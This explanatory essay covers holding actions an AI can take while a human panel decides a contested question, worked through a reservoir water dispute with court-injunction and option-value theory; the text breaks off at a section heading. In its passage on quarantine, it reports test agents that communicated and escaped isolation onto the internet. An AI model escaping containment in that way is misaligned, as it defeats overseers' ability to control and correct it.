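# Holding Actions and Interim Measures While an AI Awaits a Collective Decision

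## What a holding action is and why a waiting AI needs one

A holding action is a temporary measure that keeps options open before a decision. For example, a court may forbid the sale of a house while two people litigate over who owns it. AI systems come to need holding actions as people put them in charge of things that keep changing. When an AI refers a contested question to a group of people, it must still handle the disputed thing during the interim period, which lasts until the group gives a binding answer.

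Suppose an AI runs a small town's reservoir. It reads the gauges, forecasts inflow, and controls both the gate to the farmers' irrigation canal and the intake for the drinking-water works. By early summer the reservoir holds too little water to meet demand. The farmers claim a block of the stored water for crops already in the ground, but the drinking-water authority claims the same block as a reserve for the dry months. The town's water department, which operates the AI, has no rule that settles the dispute, so the AI refers it to a panel of citizens, who will rule in 30 days.

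If the AI shuts the canal gate for those 30 days, the crops may fail before a ruling for the farmers can help them. If it opens the gate, the water runs onto the fields, and a ruling for the authority comes too late to save the reserve. Switching the AI off also affects the dispute, because the gates stay where they last stood, which suits one claimant better than the other. Nobody then adjusts them when a storm comes. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping a machine requires an institutional practice as well as a switch. In a chemical process plant, for example, an abrupt halt can cause the leak that the operators feared. A reservoir has no obvious safe state, meaning a condition in which a halted system can be left without causing harm.

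So none of the options amounts to doing nothing. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should hold back, argues similarly that a person's choice to proceed despite uncertainty is a decision others can examine and challenge, whereas an agent typically proceeds without recording what it did not know. Waiting should be recorded as a decision too. An AI that keeps a gate shut for a month has allocated a month's water, and it should log that as an allocation.

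### Why the group takes weeks, and what that leaves open

A collective decision is a ruling by a group under a procedure, such as a vote, panel, court or assembly. The procedure distinguishes a panel's ruling from the opinions of the members who reply first. Farmers and townspeople need notice of the question early enough to respond. The members then have to deliberate, which takes meetings and evidence. A quorum, the minimum number who must attend for a ruling to count, makes the date depend on when enough members are available. The losing side may also have a right of appeal, which can extend the interim period well past day 30, so a hold that works for exactly 30 days is a poor plan.

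Some of the delay is useful. In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, a study of the orders that American courts issue before judgment, Bray (2026) explains that as a case proceeds, a court gains documents, expert reports, sworn testimony, and rounds of written argument that sharpen even purely legal questions. A judge who rules early does so on a thin record and is more likely to be wrong. He also warns that one party can use the delay to destroy the remedies the court may later want to order, and he treats protecting those remedies as the main function of an early order.

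Much can go wrong if designers confuse the questions of whether to refer a matter, what to do while waiting, and how to carry out the answer. For the first, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule. The agent escalates to a human if its estimated chance of success falls below a set threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own authority. In the reservoir case, all three conditions may well be met, but the rule's output is still only "escalate", which doesn't specify a position for the gate. Carrying out the answer raises separate problems, such as how fast to open the canal, or what to do if the panel awards more water than remains. Holding actions cover the period between referral and ruling, when an AI that handles both faultlessly could still use up the disputed water.

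### Four forms of hold

A pause stops an activity but keeps its state, so the activity can resume where it stopped. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting AI agents to business software, describes how this can work. When an action needs approval, the software saves the action's full context (the tool, its parameters and the risk assessment), sends a request to the approver and suspends that chain of work. Once the approver agrees, the software reloads the context and continues from the same point. Either the AI or its operator can carry out a pause, and ending one takes little effort, but the paused work does not get done in the meantime.

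A pause cannot preserve the world outside the software. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task, separates the agent's own context, which designers can always roll back, from the agent's effects on its surroundings, which they can roll back only in part. Neither kind of rollback recovers the time spent. If the AI saves a release order on day 1 and resumes it on day 30, the order's parameters are intact, but the reservoir is at a different level. *Agent-First Tool API* lets the agent do other tasks while it waits, which is sensible in an office. At the reservoir, though, those tasks include topping up the drinking-water tanks, which uses the water in dispute.

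Quarantine preserves the AI but cuts it off from what it could affect. The water department would take away the AI's control of the gates, let it go on reading the gauges, and send staff to work the gates by hand. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which cut its permissions or its access to tools. Quarantine is close to a soft stop. The operator has to impose it, since a system that restricts its own access can also restore it. Quarantine also preserves the AI's memory and records, which the panel may want to inspect if anyone suspects that the AI had been sharing the water unfairly. It takes staff time, and it cannot preserve the service that the AI was giving to people outside the dispute.

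A quarantine can also fail. Perez recounts that in July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. Even a perfect quarantine of the AI doesn't settle what happens to the water, because the staff at the gates must still choose a position for them.

Merriam-Webster's *Escrow* defines escrow as a deed, money or property that a third party holds and hands over only when a condition is met. The water department might pump the disputed block of water into a neighbouring district's reservoir, with instructions to release it only on the panel's ruling. Neither the claimants nor the AI could then use it up. Pumping and storage cost money, and some water may be lost on the way.

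That last item can be large. After a tropical storm in September 2014 swelled the Pecos River, Texas asked New Mexico to store Texas's share of the water in a New Mexico reservoir until Texas could use it. Benson, in *Court sides with New Mexico over Texas in interstate water dispute*, reports that nearly 7 billion gallons evaporated over several months. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules for New Mexico in Pecos River water dispute* (2020) gives the loss as about 21,000 acre-feet, which is roughly the same amount. The official who administers the river for the Supreme Court decided that Texas should bear most of the loss because it had asked for the storage. According to K&L Gates' *When Water Rights Evaporate* (2020), he made that ruling in September 2018 and Texas sought review that December. The Court upheld his ruling two years later, about five years after the storage ended.

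The Pecos arrangement only resembles escrow, because New Mexico was the other party to the river agreement, not a neutral keeper. The one dissenting judge also stressed that a federal agency had actually decided to hold the water, for flood control. Even so, the practical lesson still applies, and the parties should settle who bears the losses before the water moves. Whatever the storage terms, water can stop being useful while it is held, since a crop that needs it in July gets no benefit from a release in September.

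A minimal footprint means continuing to act, but only in ways that change as little as possible and that someone can undo. Governments have long done this. *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2024), from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, sets out how ministers behave between the dissolution of the lower house and a clear election result. Ordinary administration continues, but ministers avoid major policy decisions, significant appointments and major contracts so as not to limit the next government's choices. If a post cannot stay empty, they can make an acting appointment. If a contract cannot wait, the agency can include a clause that lets an incoming government terminate it. If a major decision is unavoidable, the minister usually consults the opposition first but does not need its agreement.

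In the reservoir case, the AI would keep supplying the town's taps at the usual rate and refuse to sign a season-long irrigation contract. The AI carries out this form of hold itself, within limits its operator writes. The hold preserves the services people depend on, but it requires judgement, because somebody has to say which acts are minor. PM&C gives no formula for that, though one of its tests is useful here: whether a decision counts as major depends partly on whether the two sides are fighting about it. By that test, a small release into the canal is a major act. A minimal footprint cannot preserve a standstill, because thirty days of ordinary use lower the water level, however modest each day's draw.

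### Degrees of reversibility

All of these forms rely on reversibility, which comes in degrees. An act is more reversible when undoing it takes fewer resources and less time, and restores the earlier state more completely. *POLAR* (2026), a method for screening AI agents' actions, treats reversibility as a score rather than a yes or no. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The last column below applies their classes to the reservoir.

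| Class | Criterion | Suggested freedom | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Reading a gauge |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing an unpublished gate schedule |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Drawing water that a neighbour has contracted to replace at a fixed price |
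| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort; physical changes fall here | Ask each time | Opening the canal gate |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the effect | Never act alone | Publishing farmers' private water records |

By their definition, exact restoration requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent can already write it back without anyone's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Because of the last condition, restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure.

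Restoring the earlier state can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the file from a saved copy. In all four versions of the test, the restoration erased the second writer's work. A more careful procedure preserved that work by comparing the versions and removing only the agent's edit. Where both edits touched the same line, it left the file alone and deferred. At the reservoir, a farmer might plant a second field on day 10 because the canal is running. Returning the gate to its old position on day 20 would cut the flow and ruin that field.

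Whether someone can undo an act is also a separate question from how much undoing it will cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that shops online. Every step costs 1 unit, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. The agent can always reverse adding an item to the basket for 1 unit. Once it has placed the order, getting back to a full basket means cancelling, searching and adding the item again, for 3 units. If the order has already shipped, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling, and the total is 12. These totals assume that the item stays in stock. It may sell out while the agent is adding it, which sends the agent back to searching, and this can happen any number of times. The model assumes that the agent eventually succeeds, but it sets no upper limit on the cost. Canonaco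 and colleagues therefore use two budgets, one for the cheapest reversal that might work and one for the worst case of a reversal that is certain to work. The second matters more for a waiting AI, and an assurance such as "We can probably buy the water back" addresses only the first.

Grades of this kind still depend on who assigns them. Sufi, with suggestions from an AI, rated 148 software tools that the project had already classed in draft. His rating matched the draft for 75 tools, was more severe for 67 and was milder for six. The two researchers do not treat this as a measure of accuracy, because the review was neither blind nor independent. It does suggest that people who accept the same five definitions can disagree about what counts as an outsider seeing a change, or about who can reverse it. The classes are also coarse for physical systems. Opening a gate for a minute and opening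 it for a week are both physical changes, so both are labelled R3.

### Irreparable harm, baselines and neutral holds

Irreparable harm is harm that a later ruling or payment cannot make good. It is easy to confuse with the effect of an irreversible act, but whether an act can be undone does not determine whether its harm can be repaired. Water that has soaked into a field cannot be recovered, but its loss is reparable if the authority can buy the same amount elsewhere in time and someone pays for it. A shut gate can be reopened in a minute, but if the orchard behind it has died for lack of water, regrowing it takes years. An AI that checked only whether it could undo its own commands would wrongly treat shutting the gate as harmless.

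Bray would have a court count both the irreparable harm that follows if it does nothing and the irreparable harm that its own order causes, including harm to third parties. Security can reduce either one. If the farmers post a bond large enough to cover the authority's losses, those losses are no longer irreparable, but the bond does little for a household that loses its water supply.

Measuring the harm a hold does requires a baseline to compare its effects against. For the reservoir, the baseline could be the gate position on the day the dispute began, the releases of an ordinary June, or the flow of the river if the town had never built the dam. Suppose the gate stood half open when the farmers first complained. Compared with that position, shutting it takes water away from them. But if the baseline is an ordinary June, and the canal normally stays dry until July, shutting the gate takes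 nothing from them and only ends an early favour. The choice of baseline decides which side appears to be asking for a change, even though the physical act is the same.

A neutral hold leaves each possible final decision about as available, and as likely, as it was before. Availability is mostly a physical question of whether the panel can still give the water to either side on day 30. Likelihood depends on the panel members. If the canal has run for a month and the fields are green, a ruling for the authority would visibly kill crops, and some members may shrink from a ruling they would have made on day 1. A hold can therefore keep every decision available while making some less likely. It may also become the reversion point, the outcome that stands if the panel never agrees.

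The AI probably can't be strictly neutral at the reservoir, because crops grow and water evaporates whatever it does. But it can keep its holds short. Bray notes that a court can grant an interim order for a day or a week and revise it as facts come in. An AI that reads its gauges every hour could revisit its hold more often than a court could.

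## When holding is worth its cost: option value and the cost of error

Since one claimant loses something whatever the gate's position, the AI needs a way to tell whether waiting is worth the loss, and where to leave the gate while it waits. Economists have studied the value of waiting since the 1970s, mostly in cases of land development. Lawyers have studied the choice of position in the context of court orders made before judgment, and they still disagree about it.

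### What waiting is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher studied whether to develop land now or later, when development is irreversible and the future value of the untouched land is uncertain. They called the extra value of keeping the decision reversible while learning more quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, called much the same idea option value.

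Suppose a town can flood a valley for a second reservoir this decade, or leave it alone and choose again next decade. Flooding cannot be undone. It brings a net benefit of 1 in the first decade. In the second decade, it brings 6 if the valley's plants turn out to be ordinary and −4 if one of them turns out to be the source of a valuable medicine, each with probability 0.5. An untouched valley brings 0.

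| Plan | First decade | Second decade, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood now | 1 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 2 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 1 (the average is positive, so the town floods the valley then) | 1 |
| Wait, and learn about the plants | 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 (the town floods the valley only if the plants are ordinary) | 3 |

Learning raises the value of waiting from 1 to 3, so the quasi-option value is 2. Waiting costs the town the first decade's benefit of 1, which is less, so the town should wait. If it will learn nothing, it should flood the valley at once. Let b be the second-decade benefit of flooding, and let E mean the average weighted by probability. Then

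quasi-option value = E[max(b, 0)] − max(E[b], 0)

The first term is the town's expected benefit if it learns b before choosing, and the second is its expected benefit if it chooses without knowing b. The difference is never negative. It is zero if nobody learns anything about b before the second choice, or if what they learn could not change that choice. If the worse case brought 1 instead of −4, the town would flood the valley whatever it learned, and by waiting it would only lose a decade's benefit.

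In the reservoir case, the AI learns the panel's ruling on day 30, before its second choice, and moves the gate accordingly. But the panel may learn nothing during the month. If its members meet on day 30 with the same papers they had on day 1, the wait has not improved their ruling, and they could have given it before the crops began to suffer.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that grow in proportion to the size of the project. Many choices, such as how far to open a gate, are not like that, and economists have since debated how broadly the result applies. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it applies more broadly than most of them recognise. But the result can fail where people are unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Drinking water is plausibly such a case, since extra water in September does not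 make up for a household's shortage in July.

The valley example also assumes that the town learns while it waits, but sometimes people learn only by acting. Bray gives the example of a new regulation that someone challenges before it takes effect. The court has only rival experts' predictions of what the rule will cost, and it could learn the true cost by letting the rule run. An order that blocks the rule for everyone would prevent this, so he favours orders that protect only the person who sued, at least while the rule is new. Once a rule has been in force for years, there is little left to learn from enforcing it. In the canal dispute, if the claimants disagree about how much water seeps away before it reaches the fields, the panel would learn more from a small measured release than from a month with the gate shut.

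### The cost of being wrong

Whatever the AI does with the gate while it waits, the final decision may show that it chose wrongly. The loss from a wrong interim measure is its error cost. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf based a rule for courts on this cost. Eric Brooks (2023) summarises the rule in an essay in the *Washington University Law Review*, writing that a court should order a preliminary injunction when doing so minimises the expected amount of "legally unjustified irreparable harm".

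A federal appeals judge put the rule into algebra. In the dispute before Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a maker of surgical staplers had dropped its American distributor. The distributor sued and obtained an order that kept the contract alive until trial, and Posner upheld the order. A judge who acts on an incomplete record, he reasoned, should choose the course that minimises the costs of being mistaken. The judge should grant the order only if

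P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff, the party asking for the order, will win at trial, and Hp is the irreparable harm the plaintiff suffers if the court refuses the order. The defendant's probability of winning is 1 − P, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant suffers if the court grants the order. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Harm to outsiders counts in Hp if refusing the order causes it, and in Hd if granting the order causes it. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning can still get the order, but only if Hp is more than one and a half times Hd.

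Only irreparable harm counts, because the final judgment can deal with the rest. In the stapler case, the distributor's loss was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid damages later. Posner gave less weight to harm that is merely hard to measure, since a court's guess is as likely to be too high as too low. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, disagrees because rules of evidence discourage speculative claims, so courts tend to guess low. Even guesses that were right on average would be wrong for particular people. Anyone who designs a waiting AI has to settle this point too, because it determines whether Hd includes losses that money could compensate but that nobody can price, such as a farmer's loss of a rare seed line.

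Posner said that his formula was not a new legal standard, only a short statement of what courts already weighed, and he put no numbers into it. Estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, but nobody had worked out how much of that the distributor stood to lose, and he called the threatened loss only substantial. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, objects that the formula is useless without numbers and that it pushes judges to quantify things they cannot. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes at length, is less critical. He finds the formula helpful for seeing how the factors relate, but argues that each factor is a range of possible developments with different probabilities, so no single number can represent it.

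Mullenix's objection is less of a problem for an AI than for a judge, because a program that controls a gate has to rank its options somehow, and people can at least challenge numbers that its operator has written down. Laycock's objection applies in full, and the practical response is to check whether changing the numbers changes the answer.

### The reservoir in numbers

Suppose the AI puts the probability that the panel will favour release at 0.4, and the probability that it will keep the water in reserve at 0.6. If the AI holds all the water and the panel would have released it, the town loses crops worth 10. If the AI releases all of it and the panel would have kept it, the town loses a reserve worth 5. The drinking-water authority wants the hold, so it is in the plaintiff's position, with P = 0.6, Hp = 5 and Hd = 10. The left side of the formula is 3 and the right side is 4, so a full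 release is better than a full hold. The panel will probably side with the authority, but the loss from wrongly holding the water is twice the loss from wrongly releasing it.

The formula compares two options, but a gate can also open partway. A partial release might keep most of the crops alive and most of the reserve in place, at a loss of 2 whichever way the panel rules.

| Interim measure | Loss if the panel favours release | Loss if the panel keeps the water | Expected cost |
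|---|---|---|---|
| Full hold | 10 | 0 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Full release | 0 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Partial release, ruling on day 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial release, ruling on day 60 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 |

If the panel rules on day 30, the partial release is the best of the three measures. If the panel takes twice as long, the partial release is the worst and full release is best. The two full measures do the same damage in both cases because their damage is complete by day 30, when either the crops are dead or the water is gone. The damage from the partial release keeps growing, because crops that can survive a month on half their water may not survive two, and the canal keeps drawing down the reserve.

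So the AI needs to know when the panel will rule as well as how. Suppose it has to choose one measure on day 1 and keep to it. If the chance that the ruling slips to day 60 is r, the partial release has an expected cost of 2 + 2.8r, which exceeds the cost of full release once r is above about 0.36. An AI that can revise its choice is only somewhat better off, because by day 30 it has already used some of the water and stunted some of the crops. The panel could easily give a firm date, and doing so could change which measure is right.

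### Gains that nobody can take back

Lichtman argues that Leubsdorf and Posner counted only half of each mistake. His example is a company that holds a patent on a chemical process and sues a rival that is researching a similar one. If the court wrongly lets the rival continue, the patent holder suffers a loss. The rival also makes a gain to which it had no right, and so has less reason to invent an alternative of its own. If the court wrongly stops the rival, the patent holder enjoys protection that it did not deserve, which encourages others to sue on weak patents. Lichtman calls these gains irreparable benefits when a court cannot easily take them back. With Bp for the plaintiff's undeserved benefit from a wrongful order and Bd for the defendant's from a wrongful refusal, the rule becomes

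P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

This can reverse the answer. Suppose that a mistaken full release saves the farmers crops worth 10, and a mistaken full hold leaves the authority with a reserve worth 5. The left side is then 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 9 and the right side is 0.4 × (10 + 5) = 6, so the full hold beats the full release. In this example, each side would gain as much from a wrongful win as it would lose from a wrongful defeat. Lichtman shows that the harms and benefits then cancel, so the answer depends only on who is more likely to win. If instead one side's loss always equalled the other side's gain, as in a dispute over twenty dollars, his formula would give the same answer as Posner's. He expects neither pattern to be common.

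Petty (2007), in *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits*, replies that benefits should count for less than harms because people dislike a loss about twice as much as they like an equal gain. In one experiment he cites, researchers gave coffee mugs to some participants at random. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer offered no more than $2.25 to $2.75. Benefits are also harder to confirm, because a party may not value what it receives, while a party that asks for an order has shown that it expects to be harmed.

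Petty gives no exact discount. If the AI counts benefits at half weight, in line with the twofold figure, the left side falls to 6 and the right side to 5, so the full hold is still the better choice. That would change if benefits counted for less than a quarter of their full weight. Petty also asks why courts should add two new factors only to discount them, and suggests that the older test may be good enough.

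The idea of a harmful benefit fits the reservoir less well than it fits patents. Patent law offers inventors a set reward for a purpose, and an accidental reward works against that purpose, but crops saved by a mistaken release are still food. Farmers who expect water during every dispute do have a reason to plant crops that need more water and to prolong the dispute, so it is reasonable to count some of their gain as harm, but far from all of it. Some of the gain may also be recoverable. Lichtman notes that a court can often take away the proceeds of sales a party should not have made, but can only guess at the sales a party lost. The town could likewise make the farmers hand over part of the proceeds from a harvest.

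### The case against weighing harms

Brooks rejects Leubsdorf and Posner's approach entirely. He says a court can decide by asking either who is more likely to be right about the law (P > 1 − P in Posner's notation) or which outcome does less damage (Hp > Hd), and that each method gives a complete answer by itself. Leubsdorf and Posner multiply the two together, although one measures legal correctness and the other measures welfare. Brooks compares them to a doctor who could diagnose obesity from either a patient's body-mass index or his waist size, but multiplies the two measurements instead.

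Brooks's argument assumes that legislators weigh harms against one another when they write a law, and that the harms the law permits are the ones they decided to accept. A judge who weighs the same harms again counts them twice. If the judge strikes a different balance, the case runs for months or years under a policy that no legislator chose. The usual defence of this second weighing is that the law is still uncertain at the interim stage, so judges need other factors to guide them. Brooks replies that judges are sometimes just as unsure after a full trial, and nobody then lets them decide by their own sense of the public interest.

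What does set the interim stage apart, in his view, is that the court will get to decide again. He would therefore drop the public interest and the equities (the balance of hardship between the parties), and replace irreparable harm with option value. For this he uses a definition close to Arrow and Fisher's. If A and B are the two possible interim measures, the court should choose A when

p × ΩB > (1 − p) × ΩA

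Here p is the probability that the court will finally settle on A. ΩA is the share of A's effects that will be irreversible by the final decision, and ΩB is the same share for B. A wrong interim choice locks in a fraction ΩA of the wrong result if the choice was A, or ΩB if it was B. After a final decision both shares equal 1, so the rule reduces to the ordinary rule of choosing whichever side is more likely to be right.

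Brooks illustrates the rule with a prisoner who asks a judge to postpone his execution while he argues that the death penalty is unconstitutional. The judge gives him a 40% chance of succeeding. Over a ten-year horizon, a one-year delay uses up a tenth of the prison costs and a tenth of the risk of escape, but none of the effects of the execution, because the state can still carry it out later. Brooks estimates that the delay uses up 5% of what is at stake overall, and the execution 100%. Multiplying each share by the chance that the choice is wrong gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for refusing the delay and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for granting it, so the judge should grant it. The delay would be right even if the prisoner's chance of succeeding were only about 5%.

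The 5% figure depends on judgement. Brooks concedes that his averaging was arbitrary and that a judge must decide how much each effect matters. He still thinks this is an improvement, because the judge need only say that executions matter more than prison bills, not whether they are good or bad. His argument is fair for the execution, but it is less clear that it holds when people disagree about which effects are important.

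At the reservoir, both shares are close to 1 by day 30, since the crops are dead under one measure and the water is gone under the other. Option value then no longer affects the choice, and the rule favours the full hold because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The crops are worth twice as much as the reserve, but that no longer matters because the rule treats every departure from the right outcome as equally bad.

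Brooks's premise also fits the reservoir poorly. The water department referred the dispute because it had no rule that settled it, so no legislator has already weighed crops against drinking water. Brooks accepts that someone who thinks the law leaves gaps for judges to fill might look at costs and benefits, provided they also do so at the final stage. But part of his objection still applies, because whoever tells the AI that the crops are worth 10 and the reserve 5 has answered part of the question the panel is meant to decide. The department could ask the panel to set those two values when it accepts the referral, and leave only the physical forecasting to the AI.

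### Giving the water to whoever needs it most

Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz (2005) go to the opposite extreme. In Eric Brooks's account, they propose that a court let whoever would use the disputed thing most efficiently have it until the case is over, without trying to predict who will win. In a more precise version, the law would make the parties reveal honestly whether the harms outweigh the benefits, so the court would not have to guess. They set the merits aside because, before judgment, no court has authoritatively determined who is entitled to what.

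At the reservoir, the farmers would get the water, because the crops are worth 10 and the reserve is worth 5. The AI would not need to predict the ruling.

Eric Brooks objects that uncertain evidence is still evidence. People take an umbrella when the forecast gives a 65% chance of rain, even though the weather isn't yet settled. He also imagines two equally good farmers who both claim a field. The proposal gives the field to the one with the stronger sentimental attachment, for perhaps two years, although property law gives attachment no weight and the final judgment will ignore it. An AI would also have to worry about honesty, because each claimant gains by exaggerating its need. If the AI simply believed their figures, it would reward whichever of them exaggerated more. The honest-revelation part of the proposal is therefore essential. For example, the town might let the farmers take the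 water in the interim only if they agree in advance to pay the authority's stated loss if the panel rules against them. The farmers would accept only if the water were worth that much to them, although the authority would still have a reason to overstate its loss.

### Three jobs for an interim order

Bray thinks much of the disagreement arises because courts use one kind of order for three jobs. An order can preserve the court's options for the final remedy. It can preview the decision by showing the parties how the judge sees the case, which encourages them to settle. Or it can accelerate the decision by putting into effect now what the court would order later anyway.

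On his account, whether to preserve an option depends on the costs of inaction, the costs of action and the prospect of learning. The court works out the costs of inaction from the final remedy it might lose, the irreparable loss that would follow, and the chance that it will need that remedy. That chance depends on which remedy the court would choose as well as on who wins. If the panel is likely to compensate the losing side with money, the AI has less reason to keep the water available for both.

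The costs of action are the irreparable losses from the order itself, excluding any loss that a party would have suffered anyway by obeying the law. For the same reason, the full hold has a cost of 0 in the reservoir table in the case where the panel keeps the water. The crops still die, but the panel's ruling would have denied them the water too.

Learning, for Bray, is not something that a court can add to the other two in the same units. In the valley example it was easy to do so, because the table listed every outcome with its value and its probability. A court seldom has such a list. It can still arrange its order so that it learns more, for instance by

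- delaying the order's start while the parties gather facts;
- giving the order an end date, so that the parties have a reason to produce evidence quickly;
- switching the order on and off at set intervals and recording what happens;
- naming milestones at which it will reconsider.

The reservoir AI could open the canal on alternate days, log the soil moisture each time, and reconsider whenever the rain forecast changes by more than a stated amount. Bray also warns judges against trying to prevent every interim harm. No one can find the best order, because there are too many possible orders and too much changes while the case goes on. He would have a judge settle for an option that is good enough, which may mean doing nothing.

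An AI has little business doing the other two jobs, previewing the ruling and accelerating it. A preview from a judge is informative because the same judge will later decide the case. If the AI announces a 60% chance that the authority will win, it reveals only its own guess about what other people will decide, and claimants who settle because of that guess have been misled about what they know. Even previews from judges may not work as intended. Bray cites one model in which granting an order makes settlement less likely and refusing one makes it more likely. He also considers acceleration unnecessary for courts, because they can hold the trial sooner. Similarly, an AI that is confident of the ruling should ask the panel to meet earlier rather than carry out the ruling on its own.

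### When harms are easier to predict than rulings

Previewing and accelerating both require an accurate prediction of the final decision. Preserving options depends much less on that prediction, and Bray argues that courts are worse at predicting decisions than at predicting harm. He quotes a federal judge, Michael Mosman, on a case about forest logging. Both sides agreed that without an order the loggers would cut more than 1,600 acres, though they disagreed about what that would do to the environment. Mosman thought that predicting the winner on a hurried record was far harder than predicting the logging. He suggested that in most cases it is better to ask only whether the case raises serious questions.

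Lichtman takes the opposite view and would give the most weight to the prediction of the outcome. He argues that courts are trained to assess legal arguments, while irreparable harms are almost by definition hard to value. He admits, though, that the prediction comes true partly because the early order influences what follows.

The two views conflict less than they seem, because Mosman is talking about what will happen and Lichtman about how much it is worth. An AI at a reservoir is likely to be good at predicting inflow and crop stress, because it forecasts both every day and every day finds out how wrong it was. It gets no such practice at predicting what a citizens' panel that meets once will decide. It is also not especially good at deciding what a harvest is worth compared with a town's drinking water, which is another reason to get those values from the panel or the department.

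For an AI with these strengths, the rules differ mainly in how much they depend on its weak point. The table uses the day-30 figures to show, for each rule, how probable a ruling for the authority must be for a full hold to beat a full release.

| Rule | Full hold beats full release if the probability exceeds | What the AI must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Error cost, harms only | 0.67 | The ruling and both harms |
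| Error cost, with benefits at half weight | 0.56 | The ruling, both harms and both benefits |
| Error cost, with benefits at full weight | 0.50 | The ruling, both harms and both benefits |
| Option value in place of harms | 0.50 | The ruling, and how much of each measure's effect is permanent by day 30 |
| Most efficient user | No probability is high enough | Both harms |

The AI's estimate of 0.6 falls between these thresholds, which is why the rules disagree. If the estimate could be off by 0.2, the true figure might be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and the first four rules could each recommend either measure. Eric Brooks's rule is the most vulnerable to a bad prediction when both measures are equally permanent, because its answer then depends entirely on the prediction. It is much safer when the two differ greatly, as they do with the execution, and an AI can often measure permanence well.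 Bad predictions don't affect the efficient-user rule, but it can give the water for a month to a claimant who has almost no chance of winning.

Bray's approach requires less prediction. The AI would check that each side has a serious claim, which is much easier than putting a probability on the ruling, and would then choose mainly by the harms. He offers no formula, so an operator would find it harder to audit the AI's choice afterwards. In the reservoir case, though, the arithmetic supports him. If the ruling comes on day 30, the partial release has the lowest expected cost, or ties for it, at every probability from 0.4 to 0.8, so an error of 0.2 in the prediction makes no difference. If the ruling comes on day 60, the partial release never has the lowest expected cost, and the choice between the two full measures depends on whether the authority's chance of winning is above or below two-thirds.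 A longer wait therefore makes the AI rely more on predicting the ruling, which is the prediction it makes worst.

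## How a hold can settle the question it was meant to leave open

While the AI waits for the panel's ruling, the position of the gate can change that ruling or make it pointless. The rules for weighing harms don't account for this, because they treat the ruling as something the AI can only predict. The obvious safeguard is to tell the AI to leave things as they are, but courts have long tried to follow the same instruction and still disagree about what it means.

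### Three versions of the status quo

American courts often say that a preliminary injunction exists to preserve the status quo. The law professor Thomas Lee criticized this idea in 2001, and *The "Test"--Or Lack Thereof--For Issuance of Virginia Temporary Injunctions* (Lannetti, 2015) summarizes his findings. English judges began to mention the status quo in the mid-1800s but, according to Lee, only to explain their orders. In the twentieth century, some American courts turned this explanation into a rule, requiring stronger proof for orders that would change the status quo. Lee found that the federal appeals courts had split over the rule and that neither side had offered much theory to support its position.

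Courts also disagree about which state of affairs the phrase refers to. Some take it to mean the current situation, and others the last uncontested one. When an AI is involved, the phrase could also mean the situation that would have come about without the AI.

Suppose the canal gate was a quarter open throughout May and nobody objected. On 1 June the AI forecast a hot week and opened the gate halfway. The drinking-water authority complained on 3 June, and the AI referred the dispute that day. Before the town had an AI, its staff followed a printed schedule that would have shut the gate on 1 June. Preserving the present state would keep the gate half open, returning to the last uncontested state would set it at a quarter, and restoring what would have happened without the AI would shut it.

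Each baseline has a weakness. The AI created the present state two days before anyone complained, so a rule that protects the present state lets an AI choose the hold by acting just before it refers the question. The last uncontested state is harder to manipulate, but a party can shift it by complaining early. Estimating the state without the AI requires guessing what the staff would have done, and that guess gets worse the longer the AI has run the reservoir.

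Rewording the order doesn't help. Lee observed that a competent lawyer can almost always rephrase a command to act as a command not to act. For example, "open the gate" can become "do not obstruct the canal".

Several judges have concluded that preserving the status quo is the wrong aim for an interim order. Lannetti quotes *Canal Authority v. Callaway* (1974), in which a federal appeals court held that an interim order is meant to prevent irreparable harm so that the court can still give a meaningful decision. If the present state is causing that harm, the court should change it. Posner wrote in 2006 that asking whether an order changes or preserves some earlier state serves only to "fuzz up the legal standard".

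This is good advice for an AI too. It can compare the three gate positions by the losses each would cause under each possible ruling. A baseline is needed only when somebody has to work out who owes compensation to whom.

### The advantage of whoever makes the proposal

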